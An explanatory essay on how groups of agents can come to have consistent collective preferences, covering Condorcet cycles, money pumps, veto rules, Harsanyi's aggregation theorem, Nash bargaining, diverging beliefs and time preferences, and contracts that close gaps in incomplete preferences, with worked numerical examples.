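# How groups of agents come to act on consistent collective preferences

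## What does it mean for a group of agents to be rational?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between options, whether a person, a firm or a computer program. Agents often choose together, as when a committee votes on a budget, a couple picks a flat, or thousands of traders settle the price of wheat. Economists and philosophers have long asked whether such a group can count as a rational agent, one that chooses as if it had a single settled set of wants. Social choice theory, the study of voting and other procedures for joint decisions, began with the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France. It took off in the twentieth century with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

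A committee of rational people can still make absurd choices, and a committee can choose well even when its members reason badly. Contracts, trade, argument and the declining influence of members who predict badly can each make a group's choices more consistent over time, though none of them always does. We need a few definitions to say what "more consistent" means, and they are easiest to state for one agent.

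### Preferences, utility and expected utility

An agent prefers tea to coffee if it ranks tea higher, and it is indifferent between them if it ranks them as equally good. Its preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

An agent can pick one of two options without ranking them, so having to choose doesn't make its preferences complete. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, imagines someone who must choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If this person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. But it may well not, in which case they have a gap in their preferences, and the preferences are incomplete.

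Utility is a number that records how highly an agent ranks an outcome. Most choices have uncertain outcomes, so the agent also needs probabilities. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities that might result, each weighted by its probability. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, gives a simple case in which utility is just money. A bet wins $50 if it rains and loses $4 if it does not, and the agent thinks rain is 20% likely. The expected gain is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 4, or $6.80. Refusing the bet yields nothing, so the agent accepts. An agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility is an expected utility maximiser.

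In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences between lotteries fit this description exactly when they meet four conditions, or axioms. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or counts them as equally good.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z.
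- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y still prefers X when the same chance of getting some third lottery instead dilutes both.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

These conditions concern the pattern of an agent's preferences, not their content, so a miser and a saint can both meet them. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must meet all four. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that an agent may leave some pairs of options unranked, though most decision theorists add that it should be possible to rank those pairs without violating the other conditions.

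Most philosophers treat a person's preference as a judgement that explains that person's choices. A group may have no such judgement. Its collective preference is the ranking of options that its joint choices reveal, though those choices may not reveal any ranking.

### A majority that goes round in a circle

Condorcet found the standard example in 1785. Three members must choose among options A, B and C, and each has a perfectly good ranking.

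| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If the members vote on the options two at a time, A beats B by two votes to one, because members 1 and 3 prefer it. B beats C by the same margin, because members 1 and 2 prefer it. Transitivity would now require the group to prefer A to C, but members 2 and 3 prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that each member can maximise by choosing their favourite, but the group has no best option, because whichever one it picks, a majority would prefer another.

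The usual objection to cyclic preferences is that they can cost an agent money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of a professor in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The professor prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to this offer because it pays much more, prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship because the added prestige is worth the small loss in salary, and prefers the original offer to the associate professorship for the same reason. The dean grants each switch for a bribe of $20. After three bribes, the professor has the original offer again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the process. A money pump is a sequence of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it worse off than when it began.

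A committee can get into the same trouble as the professor even when none of its members is confused. Suppose the three members jointly hold A, and a dealer offers them exchanges at $30 each, with every member paying $10. The fee is too small to change any member's preference between any two options.

| Offer | In favour | Against | Group's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up A for C | 2 and 3 | 1 | Holds C, has paid $30 |
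| Give up C for B | 1 and 2 | 3 | Holds B, has paid $60 |
| Give up B for A | 1 and 3 | 2 | Holds A, has paid $90 |

Every member has voted for two of the trades and against one, and each is now $30 poorer, though the group has only A, as it did at the start. If the dealer had offered them the whole bargain at once, A in return for A and $90, all three would have turned it down.

Looking ahead protects the members from this pump, but not from every pump. If they know all three offers in advance, they can see that exchanging C for B only leads to paying for A, so they will stop at C. Gustafsson grants this for a single agent, then rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. His revised pump also works on the committee. The dealer first asks for a fee to leave the group with A and go away. If the group refuses, he will offer B in exchange for A, and if it refuses that too, he will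 offer C. The members reason backwards from the last offer, where a majority would take C over A. One step earlier, the choice is therefore between B and C, and a majority would take B. So at the outset the members are choosing between A with a fee and B without one. Members 1 and 3 prefer A even after paying, so the group's foresight leads it to pay for what it already had.

Less famously, a group can be consistent even when its members are not. Suppose three members compare four options, and each follows the order A, B, C, D except on one pair. One member prefers C to A, another prefers D to B, and the third prefers D to A. Each reversal creates a cycle in that member's preferences. For instance, the member who prefers C to A also prefers A to B and B to C. Yet at least two of the three members follow the common order on every pair, so majority voting ranks the options A, B, C, D without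 a cycle. The votes cancel the mistakes because each member reverses a different pair. If all three had reversed the same pair, the group's preferences would have contained the same cycle.

Majority voting is only one procedure, but Arrow proved that no procedure for combining members' rankings into a group ranking can always satisfy a short list of modest-looking conditions.

### Sure losses and forgone sure gains

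The committee in the money pump accepted a sure loss. Whatever happened next, it was worse off than if it had refused every offer. In *Coherent Behavior in Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) made avoiding such losses a standard for groups. They call players "jointly coherent" if the players do not let an outsider use them collectively as a money pump.

A group can easily protect itself from sure losses by adopting a veto rule, under which it changes its current state only if no member objects. Any member can then block every change, so no series of trades can leave the group in a state that a clear-sighted member knows is worse than its starting point. The dealer above would have sold nothing. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, uses the example of such a committee choosing pizza toppings to show that a group can be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function, because its vetoes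 leave some pairs of options unranked.

Safety of this sort can lead a group to forgo a sure gain, meaning that it refuses a set of offers that together would certainly have left it better off. A pair of bets that Elga devised for a different purpose shows how this happens. One bet wins $15 if tomorrow is dry and loses $10 if it rains. The other wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it is dry. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whether or not it rains.

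A group of two now faces the bets, one after the other. It shares all winnings and losses equally and decides by veto. Both members care only about money and know the whole plan in advance. One, a pessimist, thinks the chance of rain is 80%, and the other, an optimist, thinks it is 10%. Their expectations for the group's money are as follows.

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Dry-day bet alone | −$5.00 | +$12.50 |
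| Wet-day bet alone | +$10.00 | −$7.50 |
| Both bets | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |

The dry-day bet is offered first. The pessimist would accept it as half of the pair, but foresees that the optimist, once holding the dry-day bet, will veto the wet-day bet. So the pessimist vetoes the dry-day bet, and the optimist then vetoes the wet-day bet. The group has lost no money, and no dealer has exploited it, but it has missed out on $5 it could have had. Both members would agree that taking both bets is better than taking neither. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one member better off and none worse off, and this group has refused one.

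A single expected utility maximiser who cares only about money and has a definite belief about the chance of rain would always take at least one of the bets. The dry-day bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks rain is less than 60% likely, and the wet-day bet for anyone who thinks it is more than 40% likely. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions. Elga, writing about individuals, argued that a perfectly rational person must therefore have definite beliefs, since someone whose belief is a vague range, say from 10% to 80%, might turn down both bets. The philosopher Isaac Levi, however, held that such a person could rationally refuse each bet. Refusing both is harder to defend for the pessimist and the optimist, because each has a definite belief. Both see that the group is passing up money, but under the veto rule neither can stop it alone.

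Losses and missed gains also differ in how easily a group notices them. A money-pumped committee can find three fees in its accounts, but turning down good offers leaves no entry, so a group that does this may believe for years that it runs its affairs prudently.

### What can change over time

For a given set of offers, a group's choices depend on how its members have agreed to decide, how much weight each member has, and what each member prefers. Any process that makes the group more consistent must change at least one of these.

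The agreement is the most direct option. Before any bets arrive, the pessimist and the optimist could sign a contract that binds them to accept both. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that members with vetoes have a standing incentive to make this general kind of bargain. Or the pair could keep their own beliefs about the weather but agree to act on the average, a 45% chance of rain. At that figure, the dry-day bet is worth $3.75 and the wet-day bet $1.25, so the group takes both.

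Member weight is how much a member's utility or belief counts in the group's choices. Sometimes the rules set it, as in a weighted majority vote, where the group multiplies each vote by a fixed number before adding them up. It can also change without anyone deciding to change it. In a market, a trader's wealth determines how much their wishes affect the total, so every profit or loss changes the weights slightly. A member who leaves the group has a weight of zero. Making a group's preferences consistent can require a large change in weights. In Condorcet's example, each member disagrees with the other two on exactly one of the three votes, so new weights can produce a consistent ranking only if one member outweighs the other two together and therefore wins every vote.

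Members' own preferences can also change through argument, experience or habit. If member 3 comes to like A slightly better than C, and so ranks the options A, C, B, the cycle disappears because A now beats both B and C, and B beats C. Preferences among bets depend on beliefs, so they can change when beliefs do. If the pessimist and the optimist talk until they agree on a probability of rain, they will take at least one of the bets, whatever that probability is.

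A group's preferences do not become consistent merely because the group is open to loss. Gustafsson wants to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, and a possible money pump is enough for that, but a claim about what groups actually become depends on how often deans take bribes. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists the conditions under which the threat of loss would lead an agent to change its own preferences. The agent must be able to detect the flaw in its preferences, face a realistic enough chance of loss to make the flaw a priority, want to fix it for that reason, and have the power to change what it prefers. A committee with poor records and a constitution that nobody can amend might fail to meet most of these conditions. An outsider with power over the agent could make the change instead, and so could a process that works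 without anyone noticing anything, as when traders who bet badly gradually lose their money.

A group can also be consistent without serving its members well. Consistency has some value to them, since the money pump left all three members of the committee poorer and the vetoes cost both bettors money. But the quickest way to get it is a dictatorship, in which the group always chooses what one fixed member wants. If that member is an expected utility maximiser, so is the group. If member 2 ran Condorcet's committee, it would choose B and stay there, and no dealer could money-pump it, but members 1 and 3 would both rather have A. Even so, no Pareto improvement would be possible, because any move away from B would make member 2 worse off.

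## What would a group with consistent preferences have to want?

The economist John Harsanyi identified the alternatives to a dictatorship in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), which proved that a consistent group that respects its members' unanimous wishes must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three assumptions:

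- Each member's preferences between lotteries meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's preferences between lotteries meet them too.
- If every member ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the group. If at least one of them also strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it.

The group therefore ranks lotteries by the expected value of w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where uᵢ is member i's utility and wᵢ is a positive weight for that member.

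*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves this for two people and some fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. Each has a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut, and the group has a utility of 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. To find how much the group should value an apple for Ann together with a strawberry for Bob, we can consider two gambles on a fair coin.

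| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Second gamble | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both gambles, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither cares which gamble the group takes, so the group must be indifferent too. Since the group's utility for two coconuts is zero, its utility for the apple and strawberry together must equal its utility for Ann's apple alone plus its utility for Bob's strawberry alone. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the choice affects only Ann, so the group must rank her prospects as she does. Its utility for her apple is therefore her own utility multiplied by a constant, which is her weight. The same reasoning gives Bob's weight.

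The exact form of the unanimity condition matters. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) considers a weaker one, under which the group only has to be indifferent between two options when all its members are. A group that minimises the sum of its members' utilities meets this condition and has consistent preferences, even though it prefers outcomes that are worse for every member.

Harsanyi's group avoids Condorcet's cycle because it uses more information than a vote does. Suppose each of Condorcet's three members has a utility of 1 for their best option and 0 for their worst. Member 1 puts B at 0.9, member 2 puts C at 0.5 and member 3 puts A at 0.2. With equal weights, A scores 1.2, B scores 1.9 and C scores 1.5, so the group ranks them B, C, A. A vote between A and B would record only that member 1 prefers A, while the sum also reflects how slight that preference is. Member 1 would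 swap B for a gamble between A and C only if the chance of A were above 90%.

The unit of each utility scale is arbitrary, however. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, the group makes the same choices. Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark replied, as Greaves describes, that utilities derived from gambles may not measure well-being. That dispute matters for ethics, but a group can have consistent preferences whichever side is right.

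### How bargaining picks the weights

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the members have to settle them. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties building a machine to act for both of them. A deal between them is efficient, or on the Pareto frontier, if no other possible deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Critch shows that a deal is efficient only if it maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities.

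The proof is geometric. We can plot each possible deal as a point, with one party's expected utility on each axis. The parties can also randomise between any two deals, which gives them every point on the line between the two, so the possible points form a shape with no dents. At any point on its outer edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights, so parties bargaining over efficient deals are in effect bargaining over weights.

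In 1950 the mathematician John Nash published the best-known rule for choosing a deal. Each member has a fallback, which is what they would get if the talks failed. Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of the members' gains over their fallbacks. Suppose Ann and Bob have three plans to choose from.

| Plan | Ann's gain | Bob's gain | Product | Sum with equal weights | Sum with Ann's weight 4, Bob's 1 |
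|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 15 |

Nash's rule selects plan 2, and so does a weighted sum in which Ann counts four times as much as Bob. In general, Nash's choice maximizes the weighted sum when each person's weight is inversely proportional to their gain, here ½ for Ann and ⅛ for Bob. The arbitrary units then don't affect the choice, because if Ann's numbers were ten times as large, her weight would be a tenth as large.

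The result depends on the fallbacks, which gives members a reason to lie about them. Critch notes that one party may exaggerate how well it could do alone to get a higher weight.

### Two people who want the same cake

Fixed weights look much less attractive in an example from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which no choice of weights makes a group want to share a cake. Alice and Bob each value cake in exact proportion to how much they get. If Alice's weight is even slightly higher than Bob's, every crumb adds more to the group's total when she eats it, so she gets the whole cake. If Bob's weight is higher, he gets it all. If the weights are equal, the group does not care how it divides the cake, and the offer of one extra crumb could decide which of them gets the whole cake.

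Part of the problem comes from the odd assumption that each extra piece of cake is worth as much as the last. If each person's utility were the square root of their share, a group with equal weights would cut the cake in half, because that gives a total utility of about 1.41, compared with 1 if one person gets it all. The problem also shrinks when circumstances vary. Suppose each day's ingredients can make 1.1 cakes for one person or 1 for the other, and Alice and Bob are equally likely to be the one who would get more. With equal weights, the group gives all the ingredients to that person each day. Alice and Bob can then each expect 0.55 of a cake a day, compared with 0.525 if they split the ingredients.

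If Alice's and Bob's utilities are linear in cake, they could toss a coin for a single cake, since a 50% chance of the whole cake is worth as much to each of them as half the cake. But a group that maximises expected utility cannot prefer the toss to both of its possible results, and in 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised this as an objection to Harsanyi. Diamond thought that a group indifferent between Alice getting the cake and Bob getting it should still prefer a toss to simply giving it to Alice, because the toss gives Bob a fair chance. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk class this as a denial of the independence axiom. Under that axiom, replacing one outcome of a coin toss with an equally good one cannot change the toss's value, so for this group a toss between Alice and Bob must be exactly as good as giving Alice the cake whichever way the coin lands.

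A defender of independence can reply that the outcomes need a fuller description. Losing a fair toss and being passed over are different outcomes, and if Bob minds the difference, his utility will reflect it, and so will the weighted sum. But Harsanyi's group cannot value fairness if none of its members does.

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agency, would rather give up independence. He argues that rational agents should be able to stick to a fair procedure because they agreed to it earlier, or would have agreed to it. In *Coalitional agency*, which proposes treating a mind as a coalition of its parts, Ngo finds Garrabrant's arguments persuasive.

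Nash's product illustrates both the appeal and the drawback of this view. A group that always maximised the product of its members' expected utilities would strictly prefer a fair coin toss for the cake, which scores ½ × ½ = ¼, to giving either person the whole cake, which scores zero. But if Alice wins and the group applies its rule afresh, giving her the cake scores zero and another toss scores ¼, so the group tosses again. It would even give up a crumb for each new toss, so someone who kept offering tosses on those terms could eventually take the entire cake. To avoid this, the group must treat the first toss as binding.

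Alice and Bob can also be fair without giving up the axiom by tossing a coin once, before they form the group, to decide whose weight will be higher. This gives each of them an even chance of the whole cake, which is on the Pareto frontier, and the resulting group maximises expected utility whoever wins. If the frontier is curved at the point they want, they don't need the coin. The deal is hard to enforce because the loser of the toss gets nothing from keeping it and so has an incentive to break it.

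### Members who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the odds. The pessimist and the optimist with their bets on rain disagreed about the odds, but they could still act as one expected utility maximiser by averaging their beliefs. This worked because they both wanted money, which they would share equally. Averaging beliefs fails once members differ in both beliefs and tastes.

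Critch's main example has such a pair. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each has a utility of 0 for no cake, 20 for half and 30 for the whole. The cake will look either red or green to the robot's camera. Alice is 90% sure it will look red, Bob is 90% sure it will look green, and each knows the other's belief but sees no reason to change their own.

To act as a single expected utility maximiser, the pair would need one probability for red. Suppose the group must choose whether Alice gets a biscuit if the camera shows red or if she wins a lottery with a known 80% chance. She would rather bet on red. Bob has no stake, so the group must side with her, and it must do the same for every lottery with a chance below 90%. The group's probability for red must therefore be at least 90%, and lotteries with better odds show that it can't be higher. But if the biscuit is for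 Bob, the group's probability must be 10% by the same argument, so the group can have one probability only if it ignores one of its members.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved an impossibility theorem of this kind in 1979, and Philippe Mongin proved more general ones in the 1990s. The group has to give up either the single probability or the rule that it always follows its members when they agree.

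Critch keeps the unanimity and gives up the single probability. He proves that an efficient policy must judge each member's prospects by that member's own beliefs. It must also multiply each member's starting weight by the probability that the member gave to what the robot has observed so far. After observations o, the robot picks the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[u₁] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[u₂],

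where P₁(o) is the probability that member 1 gave to those observations and E₁[u₁] is member 1's expected utility now.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of ½ each and the cake looks red. Alice had given this a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1, so their weights, scaled to add up to 1, become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3, so the robot gives it to Alice. If the cake had looked green, Bob would have got it. In advance, each is 90% sure of getting the cake and so expects 27, more than the 20 from an even split. No fixed weights can do as well for both, because the robot always splits the cake if each member has more than a third of the total weight, and a member with less than a third gets nothing.

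The rule has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, but it revises how much each member's wishes count. Wealth in a market can shift between traders in the same way. If the members share the same beliefs, each observation multiplies all their weights by the same number, so their relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's result.

The robot's bet may not be good for the pair. It leaves one of them with a whole cake and the other with none, for a total utility of 30, when a split would have produced 40. They agreed to it only because each expected to win, and one of them was bound to be wrong. Greaves cites Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont for the view that a group should defer to its members' tastes but not to their beliefs about the facts. On that view, the group can refuse the bet and keep a single probability.

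Critch's result also assumes that Alice and Bob will still disagree after learning each other's beliefs. But if Alice suspects Bob has seen something she hasn't, she should change her own beliefs, or perhaps give up some weight in return for what he knows.

### Members who differ in patience

Members can also agree on every fact and still value the future differently. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, the number by which an agent multiplies a reward's value for each period of waiting. For example, a group might have two equally weighted members who both enjoy whatever the group receives, one with a discount factor of 0.5 and the other with 0.9.

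| Reward | Value to the impatient member | Value to the patient member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 13 next period | 6.5 | 11.7 | 9.1 |
| 10 in period 5 | 0.31 | 5.90 | 3.11 |
| 13 in period 6 | 0.20 | 6.91 | 3.56 |

The impatient member would take 10 now over 13 next period, and would also take 10 in period 5 over 13 in period 6. The patient member would wait for the 13 both times. The group takes the 10 now but plans to wait for the 13 in period 6. When period 5 arrives, it will face the first choice again and take the 10 instead. This happens because the impatient member hardly cares about distant periods, so the patient member decides what the group plans for them. The group's effective discount factor is 0.7 for the first period and 0.88 between periods 5 and 6.

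Economists call this pattern present bias and have often found it in individuals. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) show that if a group's members value each period's consumption alike, any weighted sum of their utilities is present-biased when at least two members with positive weight differ in patience. They suggest that a person may be present-biased because they have several motives that differ in patience.

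Their main theorem also covers other ways of combining utilities. If no two members have the same discount factor, the group respects unanimity, and its ranking of two consumption streams never changes when both move further into the future or when their shared beginning changes, then, given some smoothness conditions, the group must be a dictatorship.

The proof starts from the economist Tjalling Koopmans's result that such a group must have a single discount factor of its own. If no member has that same factor, Jackson and Yariv can construct two streams that the group ranks in the opposite order from every member. In their simplest case, one member has a discount factor of 0, another has a factor of 1, and the group uses the average, ½. The table applies this case to three periods and adds a third stream.

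| Stream | Value at discount factor 0 | Value at ½ | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Both members prefer the second stream to the first, but the group prefers the first. Voting does not help, because if a third member has the discount factor of ½, different majorities prefer the second stream to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third, which is a Condorcet cycle.

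Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested how people combine the interests of others who differ in patience. Each of 60 participants at a Los Angeles laboratory made 38 choices that set the payoffs of a group of three, but not their own pay. Tokens of three colours stood for consumption in three periods, and each group member's discount factor determined what the later colours were worth to them. Participants usually saw the resulting values, which ruled out mistakes in arithmetic.

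In one pair of choices, the early option gave the three members 105, 105 and 80 cents, and the late option gave them 32, 144 and 80. When both options were delayed by one period, the payoffs became 21, 95 and 80 for the early option and 6, 130 and 80 for the late one. Anyone who maximises the total will choose the early option without the delay (290 against 256) and the late option with it (216 against 196). More than a third of the participants made this switch.

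Across all pairs of this kind, 75% of participants were present-biased and only one of the 60 was consistent. About a third chose as if they cared only about the total, and the rest also gave some weight to equality. Nobody had to wait for anything, so the participants' own impatience cannot explain the bias. But each participant decided alone, so the experiment shows how people weigh other people's interests. A real committee might reach a different decision by bargaining.

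The theorem leaves a group one way to keep to its plan, which is to judge by a standard that changes with the date. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) distinguishes keeping to a plan from judging by the same standard at every date. In period 5, the group in the first example would still weight the impatient member's interests at 0.03 and the patient member's at 0.59, as it did at the start, and so it would wait for the 13. The impatient member, who wants the 10 as much as ever, would now have only about 5% of the total weight and would gain by reopening the deal. To keep using these weights, the group must remember when it began. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) makes a related point in its title, since a "non-Markovian" reward depends on the past as well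 as the present.

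## Can members who can veto each other agree on one ranking?

When members can veto each other, it is hard for them to agree on how much each one counts, because any member can refuse a proposed weighting. The group can leave this question unsettled indefinitely, with many pairs of options unranked. In 2019, Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* presented such groups as a model of markets and perhaps of human minds. By 2023, Wentworth thought that capable members would trade away some of their vetoes, because they could all gain by doing so.

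### The gaps that vetoes leave

Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and have these utilities for the toppings.

| | Cheese only | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Strangers offer John and David other pizzas in exchange for the one they hold, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. They would trade mushroom for pepperoni. They would never trade mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for mushroom, because David objects. They also disagree about anchovy and pepperoni, so they keep whichever of those they have.

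The vetoes protect this pair from money pumps, but the pair has no utility function. If we treat each gap in their ranking as a tie, mushroom and anchovy have the same utility, and so do anchovy and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni must then have the same utility too, but both friends prefer pepperoni.

What they end up eating depends on the order of the offers. If they start with plain cheese, they accept whichever of anchovy or pepperoni is offered first and later refuse the other. This is path dependence, and *Why Subagents?* shows how to describe it without cyclic preferences. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. We can count "New York via Washington" and "New York via Philadelphia" as separate states. The traveller can't move directly between them, so needs no preference between them.

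Conversely, if a ranking of finitely many options has gaps but no cycles, we can write it as the unanimous agreement of several complete rankings. One way is to take every complete ranking consistent with the group's preferences. When the group has no preference between two options, some of these rankings place one higher and some the other, so the rankings all agree on exactly the pairs that the group ranks.

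For instance, among mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, John and David agree only that pepperoni beats mushroom. Three complete rankings are consistent with this, with anchovy at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. David ranks anchovy first and John ranks it last, so their two rankings are enough to leave anchovy unranked against the other toppings. The order dimension is the smallest number of complete rankings needed to reproduce a set of preferences, including the pairs it leaves unranked. It is two here, but someone who welcomes any extra topping and never gives one up in exchange for others needs one imaginary committee member for each topping.

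Wentworth took this as a reason to think that human behaviour resembles the choices of a committee of parts. The reason is weak, because the construction yields a committee for any acyclic pattern of choices, whatever produced it. A person may leave two options unranked because they know too little about them. *Marginal Utility Matters* gives an explanation closer to Wentworth's. When goods provide different kinds of benefit, people may be "of several minds" about how to trade them off, and leaving them unranked need not be irrational.

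### A contract to close the gaps

The AI researcher Nate Soares replied to Wentworth that capable members would not accept vetoes that cost them money. Suppose Alice and Bob will get one of two offers, with equal chances. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other gives Bob $1,000,000 and costs Alice $1. With ordinary vetoes they would get nothing, since whoever stood to lose a dollar would object. If they could pay each other, whoever got the million would compensate the other. Even if they can't, they can agree beforehand to accept either offer, and each then expects to gain $499,999.50.

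Wentworth answered that no such argument will lead a pancreas and a thalamus to make side deals over energy. Soares accepted that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps, but his claim was about members clever enough to look for ways to end up richer.

Wentworth and Lorell worked out what John and David could do. Their argument concerns *strongly incomplete* preferences, meaning that the group prefers option B (here, pepperoni) to option A (mushroom) but has no preference between a third option C (anchovy) and either of them.

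Before any offers arrive, John promises not to veto a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto a move from anchovy to pepperoni. Their joint ranking, from best to worst, is now sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Each has agreed to allow a move he dislikes, but the two moves together replace mushroom with pepperoni, which both prefer.

The promises can benefit one friend more than the other, though. Suppose there will be one round of offers, with a 40% chance that the friends hold mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and a 20% chance that they hold anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. If both keep their promises in either case, John has a 40% chance of losing 1 and a 20% chance of gaining 2, so his expected gain is zero, while David's is 0.6.

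So when they sign, John tosses a coin to decide whether he gives up his veto, while David gives his up for certain.

| What happens | Chance | John's change | David's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom becomes anchovy | 20% | −1 | +2 |
| Anchovy becomes pepperoni | 20% | +2 | −1 |
| The pizza stays the same | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected change | | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The chance of ending up with anchovy is the same as under the vetoes, because as many cases move into it as out of it. The contract's only net effect is to replace mushroom with pepperoni in 20% of cases. Neither John nor David therefore needs to know how strongly the other feels about anchovy. Both gain as long as they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

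Suitable probabilities exist whenever both kinds of offer have some chance of arriving. Let p be the chance that John gives up his veto and q the chance that David does. The chance of anchovy rises gradually with p and falls gradually with q. Wentworth and Lorell first set both to 1 and compare the resulting chance of anchovy with its chance when both vetoes are in place.

- If anchovy is now more likely, they keep q at 1 and lower p. At p = 0 anchovy would be less likely than under the vetoes, so at some value in between its chance must be exactly the same.
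- If anchovy is now less likely, they keep p at 1 and lower q until the chances match.

This is the intermediate value theorem. A continuous quantity cannot go from above a level to below it without passing through that level. In the example, the contract changes the chance of anchovy by 0.4p − 0.2q. This change is 0.2 when p and q are both 1. If we keep q at 1, the change is zero when p is ½.

A group with strongly incomplete preferences can therefore find a contract that every member expects to gain from, so Wentworth and Lorell call its preferences unstable. They then prove that a group without strong incompleteness already has a utility function. They sort the options into sets, merging two sets when the group has no preference between any of the options in them. Suppose the group prefers X to Y, and Z is in the same set as X. The group must rank Z against Y, because otherwise Z would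 be unranked against both X and Y, which is strong incompleteness. It can't prefer Y to Z, because transitivity would then make it prefer X to Z. So it prefers Z to Y. Repeating this step shows that the group prefers every option in one set to every option in the other, so it can number the sets from worst to best and use those numbers as utilities.

Some groups with gaps in their preferences pass this test as they stand. In Wentworth's 2019 example, one committee member wants pepperoni and another wants mushrooms. The committee passes because we can give plain cheese a utility of 1, either topping alone 2, and both toppings 3. But it fails if we add a little money to one option. Both members prefer pepperoni with ten cents to pepperoni alone, but the mushroom-lover would veto a move from mushroom to either, and the pepperoni-lover would veto a move from either to mushroom. Most real disagreements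 are probably strongly incomplete in this way, since someone can usually add a small bonus to one of the options.

### What kind of maximiser the contract creates

Wentworth and Lorell leave open which ranking the members will settle on. If David always gives up his veto in the one-round example, both friends gain at any p between ¼ and 1. At p = 0.3, John expects to gain 0.28 and David 0.04, while at p = 0.9, John expects to gain 0.04 and David 0.52. They have to bargain over p, and Nash's rule, which maximises the product of their gains, would set p at 0.625.

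This contract implicitly uses Harsanyi's weights. If John's utility counts twice as much as David's, mushroom and anchovy both score 5 and pepperoni scores 8. A group with those weights would always trade anchovy for pepperoni and would be indifferent to trading mushroom for anchovy. John's coin only breaks the tie between mushroom and anchovy, although the two friends care a great deal about the result.

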